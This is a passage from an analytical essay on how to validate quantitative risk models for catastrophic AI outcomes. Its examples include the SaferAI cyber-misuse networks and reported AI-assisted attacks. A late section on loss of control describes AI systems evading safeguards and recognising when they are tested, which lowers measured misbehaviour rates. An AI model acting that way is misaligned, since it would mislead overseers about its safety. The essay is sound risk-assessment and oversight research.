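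Combining data from old and new systems helps only if the systems behave alike. One compromise is to give older data less weight. But if each year's records count for 70% as much as the next year's, 50 systems can never provide the equivalent of more than about 167 current system-years (50 ÷ 0.3). The team might have enough data within months if it instead tracked a more frequent precursor, such as attempted attacks that the safeguards blocked. That precursor is further from catastrophe, though, so even more of the path to catastrophe would remain untested.

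## What must a risk model be valid for?

The last step of the example network, from a serious incident (I) to a catastrophe (H), is almost impossible to test while catastrophes are rare. How much this matters depends on what people want to use the network for, because an error that makes it unfit for one purpose may be harmless for another. Rae and colleagues listed eight stated purposes of real risk assessments, including improving a design, choosing between designs, tracking changes in risk and comparing a risk with a target.

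When a risk estimate is compared with a target, the margin between them determines how large an error is tolerable. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that must have fewer than 10 dangerous faults in 10 million flight hours. If the estimate is 8, an error of more than 2 could make an unsafe system appear to pass. In a 1990 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the estimates for two reactors were a tenth of the target, so the true risk could be almost ten times the estimate and still meet the target. The margin is much smaller for the example network, whose P(H) is 0.000356. With a limit of 0.0005, the comparison gives the wrong answer if the true risk is more than 1.4 times the estimate.

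### Three claims about risk assessment

Rae and colleagues distinguish three claims made for quantitative risk assessment. The strongest is that its estimate of total risk is accurate enough to support correct decisions. They judge this false of the practice in general, mainly because separate teams' estimates for the same plant often differ more than a thousandfold. A particular assessment could still be accurate, but its developers would have to show this with their own evidence.

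A weaker claim is that quantified analysis improves safety measurably more than similar analysis without numbers. Rae and colleagues call this unsupported because they found no controlled test of it. They suggest, as one measure, counting the distinct causal chains that an analysis identifies. Researchers could give the same design to several teams, randomly assign some to use probabilities, and compare how many valid chains each team finds per day of work.

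The weakest claim is that quantified analysis has some benefit. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but not very helpful, because such analysis is slow and expensive. A method with a small benefit can make a safety programme worse if it takes money away from better methods.

Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argues that analysts use quantified analysis to understand how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention first. This defence does not rely on the accuracy of the total risk estimate. For example, engineers had identified 313 failure scenarios for the space shuttle's power units and put 106 on a critical list. A quantified analysis then attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list.

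That 99% came from the analysis itself, so it is not evidence that the analysis ranked the scenarios correctly. Apostolakis's example of a chemical weapons incinerator is more convincing. While the incinerator was under construction, analysts found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay there, which was sensible whether the probability was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But a team working without probabilities might have found the same hazard, so the example is stronger evidence that probabilistic analysis is useful than that it is superior to other methods.

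Apostolakis also acknowledges that quantified analyses deal poorly, or not at all, with software failures, safety culture and operators' mistakes during an accident. The National Academies note that no valid method exists for quantifying some important elements of risk.

The shuttle is a rare case in which the flight record could also test the estimate of total risk. Some old studies put the probability of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights, while another early analysis gave a range from one in 230 to one in 76. By 2003, two of 113 flights had ended in disaster. At one in 100,000, the probability of two or more losses would be less than one in a million, so the record refutes that figure. At one in 76 it would be 44%, so the record is compatible with the upper end of the range, but it is also compatible with a risk of one in 30. Apostolakis considers it more important that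 NASA made very little use of any of these numbers.

### True risk and honest uncertainty

In *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, Aven and Heide (2009) explain that the meaning of validity depends on the aim of the analysis. Analysts can aim either for numbers close to the true risk or for probabilities that adequately describe their own uncertainty. According to Rae and colleagues, Aven and Heide think analyses are unlikely to estimate a true risk accurately in practice.

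Expressing uncertainty faithfully is a more realistic goal, and it is useful because, as Apostolakis points out, the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone analyses it, and people have to make decisions anyway. But it is not enough for a regulator who must compare P(H) with a limit of 0.0005. One assessor might honestly arrive at 0.0003 and another, who knows different things, at 0.003. Both assessments are valid expressions of uncertainty, but the system passes under the first and fails under the second. A developer who was free to choose the assessor could therefore get a pass by hiring the more optimistic one, without anyone being dishonest.

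A single probability can also hide a small chance that the risk is far above the limit. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.003. The average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.00039, which is below the limit of 0.0005, even though the higher value is six times the limit. The regulator therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the average or to a level that the assessor is, say, 95% sure the risk does not exceed. The system in this example would meet the limit only if it applied to the average.

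Even the stricter rule depends on how much the assessor knows. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven proposes calling food safe only if the judged probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. A regulator could apply the same two conditions to the example network by asking what evidence supports each table entry. Only expert judgment supports the 0.10 probability that a failed response leads to catastrophe, so the network would probably fail the second condition, even if its experts were honest.

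In *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide, Rosqvist (2010) argues that the expert's mental model is central to validating analyses of rare and severe events. An expert who pictures one system at a time may sincerely support a P(H) of 0.000356 without ever considering simultaneous incidents that overwhelm the response. Including those incidents raised P(H) to 0.00133 in the section on experts' approval, well above the limit. The original number accurately reflected the expert's uncertainty, but only about the possibilities the expert had thought of.

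Aven (2012, *Conclusions*) reports that quantitative risk assessments do not in general meet the requirements of reliability and validity. Some meet them under certain conditions, which depend on the aim of the assessment.

### Ranking two safeguards

Suppose a government can afford either better access controls or continuous monitoring, but not both, and the two cost the same. Safeguards (S) would hold in 85% of years with better access controls and in 95% with continuous monitoring. The table shows P(H) for each option, first with the network's figure for how many incidents become catastrophes and then with a figure ten times higher.

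| | No new safeguard | Access controls | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| P(I) | 0.0188 | 0.0157 | 0.0097 |
| P(H) if 1.9% of incidents become catastrophes | 0.00036 | 0.00030 | 0.00018 |
| P(H) if 19% do | 0.0036 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 |

Monitoring is the better choice whether 1.9% or 19% of incidents become catastrophes. But all three options meet the limit of 0.0005 at 1.9%, and none does at 19%. A government that knows only that this percentage is the same for both safeguards can rank them, but it cannot tell whether either makes the system safe enough.

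The two uses also need very different amounts of evidence. To check the ranking, auditors could test each safeguard on 100 systems, without waiting for any incidents. Monitoring might fail on 5 and access controls on 15. If the two were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large in monitoring's favour would be less than 2%.

The existing system meets the limit only if no more than 0.0005 ÷ 0.01876 = 2.7% of incidents become catastrophes. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 111 incidents in a row without a catastrophe, or about 5,900 system-years. Even if the network's 1.9% were exactly right, the probability of such a run would be only 12%. This calculation assumes that the incident rate is already known.

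The ranking still depends on assumptions that need checking. It would reverse if incidents under monitoring were more than 1.6 times as likely to become catastrophes as those under access controls, perhaps because staff relied on the monitor. It could also reverse if access controls failed only on systems without the dangerous capability (C). P(I) would then be 0.0081 with access controls, lower than the 0.0097 with monitoring, so the auditors should report results separately for systems with and without C.

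Rankings can go wrong for a more basic reason when analysts use scores instead of probabilities. *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (Lathrop, Roed and colleagues, 2019), a checklist from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a major model in which analysts multiplied experts' likelihood ratings. The ratings showed only which events were more likely, not by how much. Suppose one attack has two steps rated 2 and 2, and another has steps rated 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 3, so the first attack looks more likely. Relabeling the ratings 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 5 preserves their order but changes the products to 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Lathrop and colleagues report that the model's rankings reversed in the same way.

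### Matching the evidence to the use

The 2017 review by Goerlandt and colleagues covers theories of validity and ways to test an analysis. According to *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), the review presents three practical tests. A reality check compares the analysis with operating experience at similar installations. A benchmark compares it with a parallel analysis of the same installation. In a peer review, technical experts examine the results.

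Reality checks have found serious gaps in safety analyses. Rae and colleagues describe a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' accidents and incidents over the following years. The analyses had missed significant hazards. They were best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying management and design problems. This is strong evidence because the analysts could not have fitted their lists of hazards to events that had not yet happened.

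Even when the harm is fairly common, checks against real losses can disagree. In *Safeguarding the usability and credibility of flood hazard and risk assessments*, Merz, Blöschl and colleagues (2024) cite one comparison in which modelled flood losses in the UK were 2.1 to 9.1 times what insurers had paid. In another, the model and the insurers' figure differed by only 2%. They also warn that extreme floods often have different mechanisms from ordinary ones, so a model that fits frequent floods may fail on rare ones.

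Merz and colleagues define validation as evaluating whether a model suits its intended use, and recommend that every assessment state that use. They propose seven criteria. Three concern the process: participation by the people affected, objectivity, and whether others can check the work. Another three concern the results: accuracy, a clear statement of uncertainty, and the potential for a gross error, such as leaving out an important way for a flood defence to fail. The last criterion is how much harm would follow if the assessment were wrong.

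This last criterion distinguishes the two uses of the example network. If P(H) were ten times too low for every option, the government would still choose monitoring, but a regulator who relied on the same number would approve a system with seven times the permitted risk.

Merz and colleagues argue that because nobody can observe flood risk directly, validation should focus on whether a model is adequate for the decision instead of whether it corresponds to reality. This works for the choice between safeguards but does not help the regulator, who needs a number close to the true risk. Stating a model's intended use can narrow what it has to get right, but validating it for a demanding use is still hard. Merz and colleagues also leave users to decide how well a model must satisfy each criterion.

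Lathrop and colleagues' battery requires mostly explanation and documentation. It has 66 tests, 17 of them about uncertainty, in 15 categories. Analysts answer each test with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and explain what any "no" means for the decision. Because the goal is full disclosure, an analysis can receive many negative answers and still comply. For the example network, a regulator would learn from the answers that the final table is not based on data. But the battery requires only that analysts validate the model by the normal standards of their field, which is a weak requirement in fields where validation is uncommon.

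### The maturity model

Rae and colleagues offer a stricter scheme, a "maturity model" that sorts 78 possible flaws into four levels by how badly they can undermine an assessment. To reach a level, an assessment must have none of the flaws from the levels below it. The scheme also has an ideal level above these four, which no assessment can reach. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the example network.

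| Level | Meaning | Examples of flaws | In the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Reviewers cannot tell how the analysts did the work | No description of the methods or the system's boundary | No record of where the 0.10 in the table for H came from |
| 2. Invalid | Flaws cause far more uncertainty than the gaps in knowledge do | Missing causal paths; results that exactly meet a target | No way to represent many systems failing together |
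| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Flaws cause about as much uncertainty as the gaps in knowledge | False assumptions of independence; no rival models | No arrow from C to S, without a check that they are independent |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree | Disputed use of data from similar systems | Disagreement about whether drills predict real responses |

Without a record of where the 0.10 came from, the network is at level 1. Adding the record would raise it to level 2 at most, however carefully the modeller checks the arrow from C to S, because the network cannot represent simultaneous failures. Omitting simultaneous failures would not be a flaw if the modeller had explicitly excluded them from the scope. The network could then be adequate for studying single systems, but a regulator would need another model for the excluded risk.

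The order of the levels helps in deciding what to fix first, but it does not always match how serious the flaws are. False independence, for example, is a level 3 flaw, which should distort a result without dominating it. Yet Rae and colleagues once saw an assessment that gave a containment system a failure probability of 10⁻⁷² because the analysts had assumed that its twelve bolts would fail independently. This is the result if each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If there were even a one-in-a-billion chance of a single fault breaking all twelve, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10⁶³.

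Rae and colleagues checked their list against the literature, their own experience and nine published peer reviews of risk assessments. All but two of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one of the reviews, which is good evidence that the flaws are real. The check for completeness was much weaker, because they added any error they found that was missing from the list, so the list was bound to cover its own sources. They did not test whether assessments at higher levels give more accurate numbers, and they describe the model as a hypothesis that needs evaluation.

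### How well reviewers find faults

All these schemes rely on people to recognise flaws. Apostolakis writes that nobody should use the results of a quantified analysis in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Rae and colleagues see expert review as typically the only way to find flaws, but note limited evidence that it works. In one of their nine cases, a review of a US assessment of gluten in food, one reviewer found mainly level 1 flaws and another mainly level 4 flaws. With only one of these reviewers, the agency would have received a very different verdict.

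The most direct evidence comes from a checklist for reviewing safety analyses. *QUASA a method for assessing the quality of safety analysis* (1992) compared the deficiencies the checklist revealed with real incidents and accidents, and concluded that it could reveal most of the significant deficiencies. In *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen (1990) described the results of the same kind of test as only a basis for further research, because time and resources were limited. In *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen used the method on only four analyses.

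Incidents are a good standard for this purpose because they do not depend on the reviewers' opinions. But they reveal only flaws that have already caused trouble. A mistake in the table for H could go unnoticed through hundreds of incidents, so a checklist that did well in this test might still miss it.

Research on scientific journals gives a further reason to doubt that reviewers would notice a wrong mental model. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress examined the work of 45 reviewers on 12 articles for the medical journal *The BMJ*. The reviewers were effective at detecting errors in the studies but much less aware of errors in the mental models behind them. The sample was small, and reviewing a medical article is different from reviewing a risk model. In a 2026 review of randomised experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, Boudreau notes that researchers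 have done little to test the effects of peer review, even in science.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers planted known faults in a risk model and counted how many the reviewers found. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose researchers put ten wrong table entries into a large network and delete ten correct arrows. The reviewers find eight of the wrong entries but only three of the missing arrows. They also find four wrong entries and three missing arrows that were not planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones of the same kind, the network originally had about five wrong entries and ten missing arrows, so about one wrong entry and seven missing arrows remain.

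The researchers should plant faults that resemble mistakes modellers have made before, since obvious errors would make the reviewers look better at finding faults than they are. Some faults should raise P(H) and others should lower it, because reviewers may look harder for mistakes when a result seems alarming. But researchers can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, so even a perfect score would not show that reviewers could find one.

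## What validation could a network forecasting catastrophic AI outcomes credibly claim?

Regulators have begun to ask for AI risk models before anyone has agreed on how to validate them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the most advanced models are expected to model and estimate systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have no consensus on what those are. California's law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it also leaves the methods largely open. A developer could therefore submit an untested Bayesian network, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it.

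### The networks that exist

The two leading proposals that Jackson and colleagues compared in September 2026 both use Bayesian networks, and both have been applied only to cyberattacks. The larger project is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a team led from the research organisation SaferAI. It contains nine networks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each network estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small companies by criminals without useful AI, the calculation is

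10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 0.064 is itself the product of the success probabilities of several steps, because an attack fails if any step fails. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. For example, the SaferAI team gives the criminals a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files and blocking recovery.

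Experts estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This handles dependence between steps better than treating them as independent. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, the true probability of success was 30%, but assuming independence gave 3%. Success at one step suggests that the AI system is one of the better ones, which raises the probability of success at the next from 0.5 to 0.82. Conditioning on the previous step therefore gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴ = 23%. The SaferAI team treats conditioning on the previous step as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, but in this example the two are equivalent only if the experts understand "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every earlier step succeeded.

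The networks use two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each step, experts estimate how much attackers would gain from an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The team then calculates the damage if attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025, and if they have unrestricted access to an AI that can solve all the tasks on both benchmarks.

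Some of the links between benchmarks and steps are weak. The network uses Cybench to predict the outcome of ransom negotiations, because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. The team acknowledges that neither benchmark suits this step and that it found no suitable benchmark for social engineering.

None of the nine networks estimates the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean 125 attacks costing $0.8 million each, or a 10% chance of one attack costing $1 billion. Only the second would be a catastrophic risk under the Californian definition. The scenario closest to a catastrophe is an attack on a large American electricity company that cuts off about a million customers, but the network for it also outputs an average loss. The team recommends modelling extreme losses separately, because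 experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

The other proposal, from Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, is to use a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI system has crossed a limit on acceptable risk. Their example is a small phishing network in which nodes such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters determine whether an employee opens a malicious message. It illustrates the method and is not meant to produce usable estimates.

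### The validation done so far

The SaferAI networks have had some expert review, mostly by one person at a time. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios. One expert then reviewed each network's figures for a world without AI, and the team usually accepted corrections. The team warns that seeing the finished figures first may have biased reviewers towards them.

The team also ran a small version of the planted-error experiment described in the previous section, falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice a missing step.

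*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* relies on human estimates of AI's effects in only one network, which models ransomware attacks on small companies. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part, each giving about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

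Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight networks, and one specialist checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware network, where the team could compare the two groups, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the humans were closer to the truth, the damage forecasts from the other eight networks may also be far too low.

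The strongest check in the report is a calculation in an appendix. The ransomware network implies that its ten groups of ten people collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. The team estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide carry out such attacks. At the same income per person, total ransoms would be about $600 million, and a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. The network could have failed this test badly. But the calculation tests only the product of several numbers, so twice as many attempts with half the success rate would match equally well. It also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage in the network.

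The networks did less well on the direction of effects. An AI that can solve harder tasks in addition to all the easier ones should help attackers at least as much, but the simulated experts sometimes estimated that it would help them less. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose consistently with task difficulty, perhaps partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once.

In two of the nine networks, giving attackers the best AI of 2025 reduced the expected damage. One possible explanation, suggested by the simulated experts, is that AI tools get in the way of skilled attackers. But the team also traced the reduction to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower than those in the original estimates. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the expensive case reduces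 the average to $1 million, even if AI has changed nothing.

The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers but considers them useful for directions and priorities. Given the two reversed results, the directions also call for caution, at least where only simulated experts supplied the estimates.

Jackson and colleagues recommend testing their own proposal for five of Pitchforth and Mengersen's seven kinds of validity: nomological, face, content, concurrent and predictive. They leave these tests to future research, and two of them would need changes to count as independent evidence. One is concurrent validity, for which they suggest checking whether the network's output correlates with the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make an AI system do harm. But they also suggest using red-teaming results to set the network's probabilities. If the same results were used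 for both, a match would be criterion contamination.

One proposed test of predictive validity is whether the network would have predicted two AI-assisted hacking campaigns from 2025. Anyone building the network now knows about both, so the test would need to use later campaigns.

### Quality checks without ground truth

Showing that a model is valid requires comparing it with outcomes, but people model catastrophes in order to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling faced this dilemma and did not resolve it. Besides the trials of single links discussed earlier, the participants suggested internal measures of quality and a running record of assumptions.

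One internal measure is sensitivity analysis, as the ransomware network illustrates. To estimate the average ransom, the SaferAI team started with a survey's "average" payment of $106,000 for companies of the right size. It treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey, to get $550,000. If $106,000 was already a mean, the network's ransom is five times too high. But only about 30% of victims pay, and recovery costs far more, so correcting the mistake would reduce the damage per attack by only 16%. An error of the same size in the number of criminal groups would change the total damage fivefold, so evidence about the number of groups would be much more useful than evidence about the ransom.

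The same correction would reduce the implied worldwide ransoms from $600 million to about $120 million, which would no longer match the observed $813 million. An input can therefore have little effect on the output and still matter for validation.

The other internal measure uses Shapley values, which divide a total change among the factors that caused it. In the SaferAI networks the factors multiply, so each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their success rate, the shares are ln 2 ÷ ln 8 = 33% and ln 4 ÷ ln 8 = 67%. The modeller can repeat the calculation with different experts' estimates. If the factors stay in the same order, that is evidence that their ranking does not depend on which experts took part. But like a directional test, this check cannot reveal an error of scale.

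Recording assumptions is less technical and probably more useful. For every number, the modeller would write down the evidence, the level of confidence and what would make the number out of date. Jackson and colleagues report that participants wanted new evidence, not just fixed dates, to trigger updates. Examples include the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack. Numbers can go out of date quickly. In the survey that the SaferAI team used for ransoms, the average payment across companies of all sizes fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

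The assumption that attackers get no useful help from AI will become particularly hard to check. As criminals adopt AI in less visible ways, fewer attacks will show what they could do without it. The participants expected that researchers might eventually have to run trials with volunteers to measure how much AI helps.

### Evidence from incidents

AI companies have published detailed accounts of some attacks carried out with their systems. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort money from them. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

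In the ransomware network, a group of ten professionals in a world without AI succeeds in about 13 attacks a year (200 × 0.064), fewer than the one person in the first case managed in a month. The crimes differ, because the network's criminals also encrypt files. The case is good evidence that AI can greatly increase what one criminal does, but it cannot show how often this happens, because companies are more likely to publish remarkable cases than ordinary ones.

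The espionage campaign gives some reason to doubt one of the reversed results. The SaferAI network for espionage by a leading state estimated that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the damage, partly because it would hinder skilled attackers. But a state-sponsored group that leaves most of its tactical work to AI presumably finds it helpful. One campaign cannot prove that AI increased the damage the group did, and the group may have been less skilled than the network assumes. Still, the modeller should ask human experts to repeat this estimate before using it.

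Incidents can also help modellers find gaps in a network. The SaferAI network for data theft by small criminal groups assumes that the groups buy stolen passwords to get in. The criminal in the first case instead had the AI scan thousands of remote-access systems for a way in. The general tactic of gaining access covers both methods, but the more detailed scenario covers only the purchase of passwords. If modellers traced every published incident through their networks, they would learn which attacks the networks cannot represent.

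Counts of attacks are much harder to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. AI may explain some of the increase, but the count does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, public trackers of software vulnerabilities also typically leave out AI's role, even when other sources confirm it.

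### Evidence from trials and forecasts

A trial can separate the effect of AI from other factors. Jackson and Raman's phishing paper cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, but only 12% for ordinary phishing messages. A network that predicted little difference between AI and ordinary phishing would have failed this test.

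The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If that rate applied to the AI-written messages, and the filter removed every message it detected, only 0.0275 × 0.54 = 1.5% of attempts would lead to a click. AI's overall effect on phishing success would then depend on how many people had the filter. If about 80% had it, AI phishing would succeed no more often than ordinary phishing did without the filter. So even if a trial gives an accurate probability for one step in the network, the network's overall estimate can be wrong if the modeller misjudges what defenders will do.

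Trials have other limits. The SaferAI team notes that nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's hackers, and that trials measure only existing AI systems. The team also hopes to publish its predictions before trials, which would be a much better test than comparing predictions with results only afterwards.

There is also some evidence about forecasts of AI ability. In scenarios from a 2022 study that Jackson and colleagues cite, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a 30% click rate, only under optimistic assumptions about its progress. The 2024 experiment found that AI had already matched experts, at a higher click rate. This is a single comparison, and the 2022 study gave no probabilities to score. But it is a reason to also test risk models with faster progress than the experts' central estimate.

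Workshop participants thought that superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, might do as well as specialists on some questions. They left open whether this extends to technical questions, such as how much a particular AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. The workshop report mentions ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, but says the benchmark does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

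Even an excellent record of forecasting AI progress would test only part of a network. In the example network, it could support a prediction of when systems will acquire the dangerous capability (C), but not the probability of catastrophe once they have it.

### The high-capability scenario as a forecast

The second SaferAI scenario, in which AI solves both benchmarks, was hypothetical when the team described it in 2025, but scores were already rising quickly. The best AI systems the team cites went from solving 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024 to 55–60% by October 2025, and from 5% of BountyBench tasks in February 2025 to 12.5% later that year. By September 2026, workshop participants were describing saturation, where the best systems solve nearly every task, as a current problem with benchmarks. Modellers should therefore now treat the scenario as a forecast, which they can check by running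 the latest AI systems on the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

The team made a falsifiable forecast that once AI could solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group would carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. This was one consequence they expected to be large enough for security companies to notice.

Most of the network's other figures would be harder to refute. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware attacks on small companies, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets.

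| Quantity | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 61% (10% to 92%) | 60% (23% to 90%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76 million ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

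The ranges for the two scenarios overlap almost completely. A count of 30 criminal groups would fit both, so it could not show whether the network was right about the effect of better AI. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, so real losses might show which group of experts was closer.

That comparison would need careful preparation. One security company put the average ransom in 2024 at $2.73 million, while another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025, so the choice of source could make a fivefold difference. The forecast also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. If such access would multiply damage by five but only a fifth of attackers had it, damage would rise by a factor of 1.8 (0.2 × 5 + 0.8), which is smaller than the change in average ransoms between some recent years.

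The networks leave out defenders' own use of AI, which could also prevent the increase. If it did, a year without higher losses would be evidence against the forecast of total damage, but not necessarily against the estimates for each step of an attack.

A saturated benchmark is a further problem because it gives the network the same score for two AI systems that both solve every task, even if one is far more capable. The modeller must then add harder tests and ask the experts for new estimates.

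### Biological misuse and loss of control

Neither project has built a network for biological misuse or for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop them. The evidence for these risks is also much thinner. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability records, while experts on biological attacks must mostly reason about events that have never happened. The paper recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, along with training in estimating probabilities and a structured way of recording disagreement.

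Keeping a record of disagreement also matters because the forecast depends on when the experts' estimates are averaged. Suppose half the panel thinks each of three steps in an attack has a 1% chance of success, and the other half thinks 20%. Averaging the estimates at each step gives the whole attack a 0.105³ = 0.12% chance of success. Calculating each expert's probability for the whole attack first and then averaging gives 0.40%, more than three times as much. The SaferAI networks use the second method, and a biological network should do the same.

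The choice of nodes is also harder to settle. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies studied specialised tools for tasks such as protein design and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, studied mainly general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both could be right, because they studied different systems. A network based on only one report would omit the other kind of AI, and perhaps also what someone could do by combining the two.

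Loss of control does not fit the SaferAI formula well, since there may be no human attackers to count and there is no baseline without AI. A network would need nodes for whether a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, whether it evades their safeguards, and whether people stop it in time. Researchers can test some of these, but workshop participants worried that AI systems may recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5% of real situations and 5% of tests it does not recognise, but in only 1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, just over a third of the real rate. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

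### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The table lists what a network's developers might claim, the test that would support each claim, and the evidence so far.

| Claim | Test | Evidence so far | Differences between risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is documented and coherent | Another team can reproduce the result and find a reason for every number | SaferAI has published one set of figures without AI in full; the phishing network is only an illustration | Possible for all three, though some biological details may have to stay with trusted reviewers |
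| It is complete relative to a named list | Reviewers trace every item on the list, and every new incident, through the network | The SaferAI team considered all 14 ATT&CK tactics for each scenario, but only nine scenarios | No equivalent of ATT&CK exists for biological misuse or loss of control |
| Its effects have the right direction | Outside experts and trials agree that each change raises or lowers the risk | Human estimates of total ransomware risk rose with AI ability; some simulated estimates fell | Trials can check many cyber steps, fewer biological ones, and loss of control only if the system behaves normally in tests |
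| Its ranking of safeguards is stable | The order stays the same with different experts and structures | Untested, because the SaferAI networks leave out new defences | Cyber defences are the easiest to compare in practice |
| Its intermediate nodes are calibrated | Forecasts with a date match later outcomes | One rough match with total ransoms; no scored forecasts | Cyber outcomes are frequent but poorly reported; the other two risks depend mostly on trials and near misses |
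| Its probability of catastrophe is accurate | Many independent outcomes match the forecast | None | Out of reach for all three |

For a cyber network, the first claim could be credible now, and so could the second if the developers name the list and say which scenarios they left out. The human-estimated ransomware network has some support for the third. The fourth and fifth are realistic goals for the next few years, because researchers can compare defences directly and cyberattacks happen every day. For a biological or loss-of-control network, the first claim could also be credible, but developers would need an agreed list before making the second. For loss of control, they could start with a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that works forwards from an AI system's abilities and backwards from possible harms. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues describes this method.

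Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the weaker claims above it. A network could forecast the number of incidents well and still rank safeguards wrongly if it reached the right total from wrong assumptions about what causes incidents. Developers should therefore state and test each claim separately.

Even strong support for the first five claims would not establish the sixth, because the example network's 0.10 probability that a failed response leads to catastrophe would remain untested. The developers could honestly report a conditional result, such as "if between 2% and 50% of failed responses lead to catastrophe, the yearly risk is between 0.0002 and 0.0011." This keeps the other entries fixed and makes clear which number is a judgment.

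### The case against using the numbers

The most serious objection to these networks is that a number can do harm even if its authors describe its limits accurately. A government official may see "$102 million a year" in a summary and never read that it covers one kind of attack by ten groups. Workshop participants warned that adding detail to a model when data are poor can create a false sense of accuracy. Someone who mistakes a lower bound for the whole risk will also be too confident, and participants noted that many current AI risk models give only lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen.

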